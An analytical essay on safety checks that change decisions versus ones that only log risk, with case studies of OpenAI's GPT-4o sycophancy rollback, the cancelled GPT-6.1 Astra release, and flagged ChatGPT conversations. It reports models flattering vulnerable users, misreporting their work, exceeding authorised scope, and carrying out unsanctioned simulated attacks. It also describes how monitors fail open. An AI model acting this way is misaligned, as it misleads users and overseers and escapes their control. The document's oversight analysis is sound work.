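# Safety checks that change decisions and safety checks that only record risk

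## What separates a binding check from one that only records

A safety check is any step in which a person, committee or piece of software assesses risk before or during an action. AI companies review a new model before they release it, and they run classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories) on what users type. Courts score defendants for the risk that they will miss a hearing. Space agencies hold readiness reviews before a launch, and government agencies write environmental studies before they build. These checks vary in accuracy, such as how much a classifier misses or how thorough a study is, but even an accurate check can be useless if its result doesn't affect what the organisation does next.

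A case's routing is what the organisation does with it after the check, such as releasing, blocking, delaying or escalating it, or sending it to a different person or system. A check is binding if its result changes the routing in at least some cases that actually arise. A check is record-only if its result is filed or displayed on a dashboard but never changes the routing. Length and formality don't determine which kind a check is, so a ten-line script that blocks the deployment of untested code can be binding, while a forty-page review that reaches the board can be record-only.

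### The counterfactual test

A check is binding if a different result would have changed what the organisation did. If a company launches a product on schedule after a review board rates it "high risk", and would have launched it on the same day after a "low risk" rating, the rating had no effect on the launch. The board may still have changed other decisions. The decision-change rate is the share of all cases in which the action differs from what it would have been without the check, and estimating it takes a statistical comparison.

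Asking only whether the action could have gone ahead without the reviewer is a slightly different test, and it is easy to run it by mistake. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human involvement in automated decisions by its causal role, and their distinction shows why the mistake matters. Some people act as a gate, meaning the process yields no decision until they contribute, as when a computer acts only once a human approves. Others act as a switch, meaning the system decides by default but they can prevent or override the decision, as when a computer gives a human a limited time to veto.

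Someone who clicks "approve" on every case still counts as a gate, because the process halts without them, even though nothing about a case ever changes their decision. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better than someone at a gate who approves everything. They also discuss the person who watches attentively and never steps in. That person has changed no output so far but would have stopped a defective one. Whether such a check is binding depends on whether defective cases ever occur, which can't be determined from a log with no interventions.

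Engineers can run the counterfactual test on software by rejecting an action and seeing whether it executes anyway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends doing this for AI systems that write and run code, in a contained environment and with deliberately introduced failures. Jarmak's own approval queue failed the audit because missing components let scripts bypass the step where they should have waited for a person. In another of Jarmak's systems, a hook blocked changes to code until someone had reproduced the bug, but it stopped blocking when a program it depended on was missing. Engineers call such a gate "fail-open". Two cases from one engineer's systems don't show how common this problem is, but they do show that a designer can wrongly believe a check is binding.

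### Three ways to use a risk score

A small model makes the difference exact. An organisation chooses among several options. Each has a score U, which the organisation tries to make as high as possible, and a measured risk R. U is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the organisation wants, in the way that user ratings stand in for benefit to users. The organisation could use R under any of these rules:

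- **Logging:** choose the option with the highest U, and write down its R.
- **Threshold:** choose the option with the highest U among those whose R is no higher than a limit T.
- **Penalty:** choose the option with the highest U − λR, where λ (lambda) is the number of points of U that one point of risk costs.

A threshold, more generally, is a level of measured risk at which a stated action should follow; here the action is to strike the option off the list. Take three options:

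| Option | U | R | U − 0.3R | U − 0.5R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

Suppose an organisation's preferred option, A, has a measured risk of 8. If the organisation only logs risk, it chooses A and records the 8, and it would still choose A if the risk were 80. A risk limit of 5 makes the measurement affect the decision. It rules out A, so the organisation chooses B, the best remaining option. If A's risk had been measured at 4, the organisation would have chosen A.

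The penalty rule is harder to classify because its effect depends on λ. A beats B when 10 − 8λ is greater than 8 − 3λ, which holds whenever λ is below 0.4. The organisation chooses B when λ is between 0.4 and 1.5, and C when it is above 1.5. At λ = 0.3, everyone involved can truthfully say that they weighed the risk, since the formula takes 2.4 points off A's score, but the organisation still chooses A, as it would if it only logged the risk. The penalty is too weak to change the choice among these options, though it could change others. If A's risk were 10 instead of 8, its score would fall to 7.0, below B's 7.1, and the organisation would choose B.

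Engineers meet the same problem when they train neural networks to satisfy a requirement. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise the common habit of adding the requirement to the training objective with a fixed weight. Their simplest example asks for the x between 0 and π/2 that makes cos x as small as possible while sin x stays at or below a limit smaller than 1. The answer is the point inside the interval where sin x equals the limit. If the limit is replaced with a weighted term, so that the task is to minimise cos x + c·sin x, no weight c gives that answer. Every weight below 1 gives π/2, the same point as with no requirement, and every weight above 1 gives 0, which satisfies the requirement with room to spare but makes cos x as large as possible.

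The same problem appears in the table if B's U is lowered from 8 to 6. A threshold of 5 still leads to B, but no value of λ does. The choice jumps from A to C when λ passes about 0.71. An organisation that raised λ slowly would see no effect for a long time, and then an overreaction.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that on well-behaved (convex) problems a penalty with the right weight gives the same solution as a limit, and that a penalty suits a soft preference. But finding the right weight can take a lot of computation. In an experiment they replicate, it took seven full training runs to bring a network to the required size. They also acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a limit that holds on the training data may fail on new data.

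Their point about accountability probably carries over best to organisations. An outsider can check whether R is no higher than 5. Someone who wants option A despite a stop result has to raise the limit or issue a waiver, which is a recorded decision to proceed anyway. Either step leaves a trace. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.3 also leads to option A, but it passes for routine tuning.

### When the check and the decision share a measure

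So far R has measured something other than U. Suppose instead that the check computes risk as 10 − U. A company that maximises user approval may well treat low approval as its sign of danger, and its safety metric would then be its success metric reversed.

Option A now has a risk of 0, B has 2 and C has 5. A passes the threshold of 5 and would pass even a threshold of 0. A risk of 8 for A would still send the organisation to B, but A can never get that result. Subtracting a penalty for risk does not help, because U − λ(10 − U) equals (1 + λ)U − 10λ, which ranks the options exactly as U does for every λ. More generally, whenever measured risk falls as U rises, a maximum risk amounts to a minimum U, and the option with the highest U meets that minimum if any option does. Such a check can reject every option when they all score badly, but it can never move the organisation from A to B.

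A shared-proxy check judges risk by the same measure that the decision already maximises, so it misses the same faults. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is a partial example, because user approval counted in both training and testing.

The overlap can be partial. If a share w of the check's score comes from 10 − U and the rest from the true R, option A scores 8(1 − w), which drops to 5 when w reaches 0.375. The check can therefore pass A even when more than 60% of its score comes from an independent measurement.

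That arithmetic bears on the growing use of AI models to check other AI models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares the mistakes of many language models, using a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes coincided. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. The models date from early 2025 or before and were answering test questions, and making similar mistakes is a milder problem than optimising the same score. Still, an overseer that shares many of the blind spots of the system it checks is partway from R to 10 − U.

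Human oversight can also stop changing decisions. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and can override its alerts at any time. After long use, though, the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the system's predictions. The clinician still has the authority to intervene, but the independent judgement that would prompt them to use it has eroded.

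Lack of power and a shared proxy are therefore separate failures, and fixing one does not fix the other. Under logging, the check measured A's risk correctly but did not affect the decision; a veto would fix that. With 10 − U, the veto is already in place, and a stricter limit or a more senior committee changes nothing because the check produces no objection. The counterfactual test needs a second question: would the check have returned a different result if the option had been more dangerous? Jarmak makes the same distinction for code review. In one of Jarmak's systems, an AI review gave a proposed change 950 points out of 1,000, against a threshold of 850. Jarmak notes that such a threshold can block code mechanically, with no assurance that the score tracks the failure anyone cares about.

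### Record-only by design

Record-only checks can still be useful, and software engineers build them on purpose to test a rule before it can break anything. Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a part of the Linux operating system, controls which files and services each program may use. In enforcing mode, it blocks and logs any attempt the policy forbids, while in permissive mode it logs the attempt but allows it. Red Hat's *Denials for Permissive Domains* gives an example in which the log holds a denial, but the accompanying record of the same event contains the entry "success=yes", meaning the program got access anyway.

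Permissive mode exists because a machine that starts enforcing with wrongly labelled files may not boot. For machines on which SELinux has been off, Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* therefore recommends starting in permissive mode, looking for denials, relabelling the files, and then switching to enforcing once no denials appear. The guide states that permissive mode does not protect the system, and it gives two more reasons to keep this period short. Programs may label files incorrectly in the meantime, which causes trouble at the switch. The log can also include denials that enforcement would not produce, because a program that would have stopped at its first refusal carries on in permissive mode and sets off more.

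A record-only stage can be a temporary step toward enforcement. Android 4.3 shipped SELinux in permissive mode, which logs violations without blocking them. Android 4.4 enforced it for a few crucial processes, and Android 5.0 enforced it everywhere.

A Content Security Policy is a list, sent with a web page, of the sources from which the browser may load scripts and other material. A site can send the list in report-only form, and the browser then reports violations without blocking them. Mozilla's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header* warns that the header has no effect unless the developer names a destination for the reports, so without one the check doesn't record violations either.

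A report-only check becomes a problem when enforcement never follows. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, surveyed the web's million most popular sites, of which 819,002 responded. Most sites with a Content Security Policy enforced it, with 170,057 sending an enforced policy and only 9,979 a report-only one. Enforcement was less common for email. Domain owners can use a standard called DMARC to tell receiving mail servers what to do with messages that fail a check on the sender's identity. Of the 398,597 sites with a DMARC record, 51.4% had set it to "none", which means failures are monitored but not acted on. That is a large share for a trial stage, though a single snapshot can't show how many of those owners are moving toward enforcement.

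Enforcing a policy doesn't guarantee much protection either, because its rules may be too loose. Helme found that 46.8% of the enforced policies contained "unsafe-inline", a setting that allows scripts written directly into the page and so lets through much of what the policy is meant to stop.

### Watching and being able to act

Much of the confusion about checks comes from the word "oversight", which people use both for watching a system and for being able to stop it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes separating the two. It uses "control" for operational measures that act before or during an event to prevent failure, such as a programmed limit or a person who can shut the system down, and "oversight" for policy, governance and review after the event. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) instead counts intervention as part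 of oversight, as a separate step after assessing the risk and deciding what to do.

Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight prevents harm only if it can trigger control. An anomaly detector that alerts an operator is useful if the operator has the means and time to intervene. It also helps if the operator has stop authority, the recognised power to halt an action without first getting anyone's agreement. An operator who must first convene a meeting can raise the alarm but can't stop the action alone. Some systems act too fast for even a fully authorised human to intervene. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection from one moment to the next, for example, so engineers build the limits in beforehand.

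Review after the event can still be useful. A bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer the next day can often reverse it. Even when nobody can undo the harm, Manheim and Homewood argue, a later finding can push managers to take more care in advance, keep the organisation from repeating the failure, and warn other firms. A check can therefore be record-only for the current case and binding on later ones, provided someone changes the rule. These benefits depend on the failure becoming known, and firms have reasons not to look hard for their own failures or publish them. Manheim and Homewood therefore see a strong case against allowing undisclosed accidents and no-fault settlements where a firm relies on this kind of oversight.

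## OpenAI's release reviews: GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In one exchange reported in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied with praise.

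OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the tests the company ran before the release and explains how it used the results in deciding to launch, so an outsider can ask whether each test could have stopped the launch.

### A reward for being liked

OpenAI makes an update like this one by training an existing model further. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The model's final behaviour depends heavily on the weight of each signal.

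For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

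An example with invented numbers shows how changes that each look harmless can together make training favour flattery. Suppose a model can give either a candid or a flattering reply to someone with a bad business plan. The primary signal scores the candid reply 8 and the flattering one 6, while users score them 5 and 9. If user approval has a share w of the total weight, the candid reply scores 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w. Training therefore favours flattery once w exceeds one third. A change that shifts a fifth of the weight to approval leaves the candid reply ahead, by 7.4 to 6.6. A second change of the same size puts it behind, by 6.8 to 7.2, even though either change would have passed a test on its own.

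### Which tests could stop the launch

OpenAI describes four kinds of evaluation before a release:

| Evaluation | What it covered | Power to block | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | None stated | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking with the model, informally a "vibe check" | None stated | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
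| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on topics such as suicide and health | Yes, for some | Did not block |
| A/B test | Reactions of a small number of real users | None stated | Favourable |

OpenAI uses the word "blocking" only for safety evaluations, and only for some of them. The blocking tests looked mainly for ways a malicious user could do harm with the model. OpenAI was also extending its tests of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it had used these more to track overall progress than to block a launch, so they were record-only checks or close to it.

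OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy in GPT-4o, not even one that only recorded the risk. The company had discussed that risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The tests that could block a release would probably not have caught it, because the person at risk from a sycophantic model is typically an ordinary user asking for advice.

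The A/B test had a different weakness. It compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI had just trained the model on those same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test was largely a shared-proxy check. It could have caught a fault that annoyed users, such as garbled answers, but not one that they enjoyed. In the invented example, the flattering reply wins the A/B comparison by 9 to 5 whatever the value of w.

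OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety, according to Kashmir Hill's investigation for The New York Times, which varunprajan quotes in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*. In the A/B test, a version called HH stood out. Four employees told Hill that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. When OpenAI's teams later looked for the cause of the flattery, they concluded that they had given too much weight in training to the exchanges users liked.

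### What the testers reported

Hands-on expert testing was the only check that picked up a sign of the problem, and the sign was vague. According to OpenAI, no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

Accounts differ on how specific the team's warning was. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of Hill's investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against the release. In the passage that varunprajan quotes, a member of that team recalls only that HH felt off, though the quotation leaves out what follows. If The Decoder is right, managers overrode a specific warning, which is worse than overriding a general unease.

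OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of some testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users who had tried the model, and later said this was the wrong decision. By the counterfactual test, expert testing had no effect on this launch, since OpenAI would also have launched if the testers had been happy. But OpenAI did discuss the testers' unease, so the check worked less like pure logging than like a penalty with too small a λ, which the favourable numbers easily outweighed.

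Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests. That seems right about the final decision. But the testers' impressions were the only evidence of sycophancy because none of the numerical tests measured it, and giving testers more power would not have fixed that gap.

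### The rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI then watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

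Monitoring after release was therefore a binding check, and a fairly fast one, but it caught the fault only after people were using the model. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company went back to a version from late March, which The Decoder reported had sycophancy problems of its own.

Users exposed the fault within days, though the A/B test, which also relied on users, had missed it. The test probably missed it because it averaged many people's ratings, and on average people were pleased. After the launch, OpenAI's most vocal users could say what was wrong. One of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. A few complaints like that barely change an average, but they are much more informative than a thumbs-down.

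### The launch-blocking rule

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would treat behaviour issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A ...". It also promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, add sycophancy tests to the release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

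These changes address both of the April failures. The testers' judgement about HH was right but carried too little weight, and under the rule their unease would have been reason enough to stop. The new sycophancy tests measure something other than user approval.

It would not have been a compelling one, though, because OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or how strongly, and it named nobody with the authority to stop a launch. The rule also covers a very wide range of behaviour. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a comment on a statistics blog, concludes that AI safety now covers all model behaviour, and approves of this because people use these models for so many things. But every model's behaviour has some flaws, so if any flaw can block a launch, someone has to decide each time which ones matter.

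Outsiders also could do little to check whether OpenAI kept its promises. Georgetown Law noted in a July 2025 brief that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Who authorised the April release and what performance threshold applied are among the brief's open questions.

OpenAI also still had a commercial incentive to win users' approval. Hill reports that in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

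OpenAI expanded its testing. In August 2025, it reported that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic. The GPT-5 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) discussed tests for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI ran such tests again for GPT-5.4 Thinking. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had separate sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. These reports show that OpenAI was measuring such behaviour, but a published measurement can still record a risk without changing a decision.

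### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after slowing the release to add safety testing. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the delay followed a finding that the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system of risk thresholds. A successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October.

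On Monday 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the new model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that the confirmation followed a Wall Street Journal report earlier that day. OpenAI's annual developer conference, an obvious occasion to promote a new model, was the next day.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model sometimes gave users an inaccurate account of what it had and hadn't done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, by continuing a task without asking permission or using outside tools and services when that could be unsafe. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* adds that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, which measure whether a model follows people's instructions and intended goals.

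In other respects GPT-6.1 Astra was an improvement. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, it wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task gets hard. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and avoiding laziness. A review that counted only finished tasks would have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra, much as the A/B test favoured HH in 2025. This time OpenAI also measured honesty and whether the model stayed within its limits, and acted on the result.

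The review appears to pass the counterfactual test, since OpenAI cancelled a planned launch after the tests went badly. The cancellation applied only to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI did sell the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new models with it.

But OpenAI cancelled only the public release. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that the year's incidents with OpenAI's agents, including the summer breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, came largely from internal evaluations rather than customer use. The company didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but described an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. If the main danger is what agents do during testing, a check before public release comes too late to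 prevent it.

### Possible causes of the decision

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with the 2025 rule, which lists deception as a blocking concern, but it does not show that the rule changed the decision. OpenAI gave up the launch despite the model's progress on other measures. The new part of the rule was the promise to act on rough proxies or testers' impressions when the numbers looked good. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on the alignment tests themselves, so a company without the rule might well have stopped it too. A harder test of the rule would be a repeat of April 2025, when the scores were good but testers were uneasy.

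While the rule was in force, OpenAI also released models with related faults. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though at low absolute rates. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra then did poorly in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests. The institute ran these tests before the public release, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

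In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This is a decline in honest reporting, one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short.

OpenAI evidently does not require each model to match its predecessor on every test of this kind, since it released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra even though each got worse on at least one. A fixed limit on how often a model may misbehave could explain all of these decisions, if only GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded it. Case-by-case judgement that became stricter in late September could explain them equally well. Jain has publicly named GPT-6.1 Astra's faults but given no scores or limit, so outsiders cannot distinguish between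 these explanations.

OpenAI had reasons to become stricter. Besides the Hugging Face breach, it had recently disclosed that its agents had targeted US government websites, and it had halted training of its most capable models after another incident on 20 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company says that incident involved a different model, but reviewers who had just dealt with an agent that evaded its restrictions may still have judged Astra more severely.

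OpenAI also faced growing outside pressure. A US Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for the same week. Florida's attorney general, who had been suing OpenAI since June, wanted a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed a slower pace of AI development that month, and releasing a model that the company's own tests had found more deceptive than the last would have been awkward.

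These explanations are compatible. The 2025 rule may have given reviewers recognised grounds for objecting, and the incidents and publicity may have made managers more willing to listen. How much each contributed matters a good deal for predicting OpenAI's next decision, because the rule would still apply after press coverage died down, while caution that depended on the coverage might fade.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the root cause of the deception, reuse the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This may well fix the problem, but if the rewards come from the same tests that reviewers use before a release, OpenAI will repeat the flaw in the GPT-4o review, where training and review both relied on thumbs-up ratings. A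 later model could then pass because it had been trained on the tests, and reviewers would need tests kept out of training to find out whether it had become more honest.

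## Flagged ChatGPT conversations: the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases

A release review takes place before the public has the model. Once people are using it, OpenAI also runs classifiers that estimate how likely it is that a user's message concerns self-harm, violence or another listed category. The estimate changes nothing until someone attaches an action to it, such as having ChatGPT answer differently above a certain score or having an employee read the conversation. Two groups of lawsuits concern the actions OpenAI did and didn't attach. One group followed a teenager's suicide in California, and the other followed a mass shooting in British Columbia.

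### The Raine family's allegations

Adam Raine was 16 when he died on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had to make less flattering later that month. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August. They want damages and a court order for stronger safeguards, including age verification and parental controls (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

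The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image in Adam's conversations. They say it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. According to the complaint, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

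If that is right, OpenAI was following the logging rule. An action triggered by a score of 90% would have occurred 23 times, and one triggered by a score of 50% would have occurred 181 times. The software also badly misjudged at least one item, scoring the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, at 0% for self-harm risk. A rule that judged each item alone would have missed that image at any threshold. The lawyers allege that OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations, and that doing so would have revealed the danger.

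The family's lawyers also point to requests that ChatGPT refused automatically, such as a user's request for the full text of a copyrighted book and Adam's request for a picture of a famous person. OpenAI clearly knew how to make a check binding. That doesn't settle what it should have done for Adam, because cutting off a suicidal person could leave them more isolated, a risk that refusing to print a book doesn't carry. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm until May 2024, when OpenAI instructed it to let users feel heard and not to quit the conversation. The family sees that change as a way to keep people engaged, though the instruction could also be defended as ordinary care.

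But OpenAI could have taken steps short of ending the conversation, such as having an employee review an account with 23 near-certain flags.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. OpenAI also said Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. In a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objected that the original complaint had quoted his chats selectively.

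The two sides' numbers can both be right, because one counts ChatGPT's advice to seek help and the other counts flagged messages. The advice changed the content of ChatGPT's replies. According to the family, the flags neither stopped the conversation nor alerted anyone else to it. The flags may not have prompted the advice either. OpenAI trains its models to recommend crisis lines, so Adam might have received the same replies with the moderation software switched off.

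On the day the family sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, in a passage that Edelson PC quotes. The lawyers also cite OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which reports how GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions. GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% over several turns. The release tests for GPT-4o therefore seem to have covered mainly short exchanges, whereas Adam's conversations went on for months.

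The Raines' case has apparently not reached trial. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* that a court had coordinated mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. A related suit is proceeding in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a judge refused to dismiss that suit on the ground that a similar case was pending in state court. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

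### Sending sensitive conversations to another model

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that when ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. ChatGPT already had a router, software that decides whether a fast chat model or a slower reasoning model answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, and OpenAI's tests had found that they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

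OpenAI began testing the router in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that it judged one message at a time and switched models only temporarily. This was a clear case of a binding check, because its result determined which model replied. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes complaints from people who had paid for a particular model and found no way to turn the switching off.

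It is hard to say how much the router helped. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported an estimated 65% fall in replies about suicide and self-harm that did not fully meet the company's standards. But OpenAI had also retrained its default model and expanded access to crisis lines, and it published no separate figure for the router.

In the same report, clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. If the router recognised a GPT-4o user's distress and sent their message to a GPT-5 model, the reduction was probably similar. None of these figures measure what happened to the users afterwards.

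OpenAI withdrew the router from most users about four months after launching it. Storyboard18 reports that OpenAI's release notes of 11 December 2025 announced its removal for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the change also ended the forwarding of distressed users. A source blamed the router for lower daily use, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The router was also expensive because it raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that their new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, did better on safety benchmarks.

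Cost and delay are good reasons to stop sending hard homework questions to a slow model, but weak reasons to stop sending suicidal messages there, because OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. The company could presumably have kept that part of the router for little money, even with many false alarms. Its argument about GPT-5.2 Instant is stronger, since switching adds only delay if the default model answers a distressed person as well as the reasoning model would. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the two models on the messages the router used to forward, which outsiders would need to check this.

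Judging messages one at a time could also miss risks, since a request can look harmless without the earlier context. OpenAI addressed this in May 2026 with safety summaries, which are short notes on earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in tests across several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI simulated the test cases itself and did not report the starting rates.

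Other changes were meant to involve someone outside the conversation. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. In February 2026, OpenAI said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact.

A newer lawsuit concerns this step. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that 23 days before his death he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted nobody. If the family had not linked their accounts, the alert could not have reached them, however well the detection worked.

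### Tumbler Ridge: a ban but no call to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees then read the posts. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that the company banned the account after an internal debate but did not contact the police until after the attack in Tumbler Ridge, a small community in northeastern British Columbia. The account's owner, by then 18, killed eight people there on 10 February 2026. Western Standard's *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting survivor files civil suit against OpenAI* reports that one of the wounded was a 12-year-old shot while trying to lock the school library's door.

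One claim about the June debate is that OpenAI's leaders overruled reviewers who wanted to call the police. The company says the user's account did not meet its standard for a referral, which *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Both could be true, because leaders could have cited the standard when they overruled the reviewers. If the reviewers thought the posts met the standard, the problem was that they lacked the authority to act on their own judgement. If they thought the posts didn't meet it, the problem was the standard itself, and giving them more power under the same rule would have changed nothing.

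The word "imminent" would have been a problem in either case. The attack was eight months away, so even someone who foresaw it and applied the standard carefully might have decided against a referral. Requiring imminence spares the police many reports about people who are only fantasising, but it also excludes the early warnings that would give them the most time to act.

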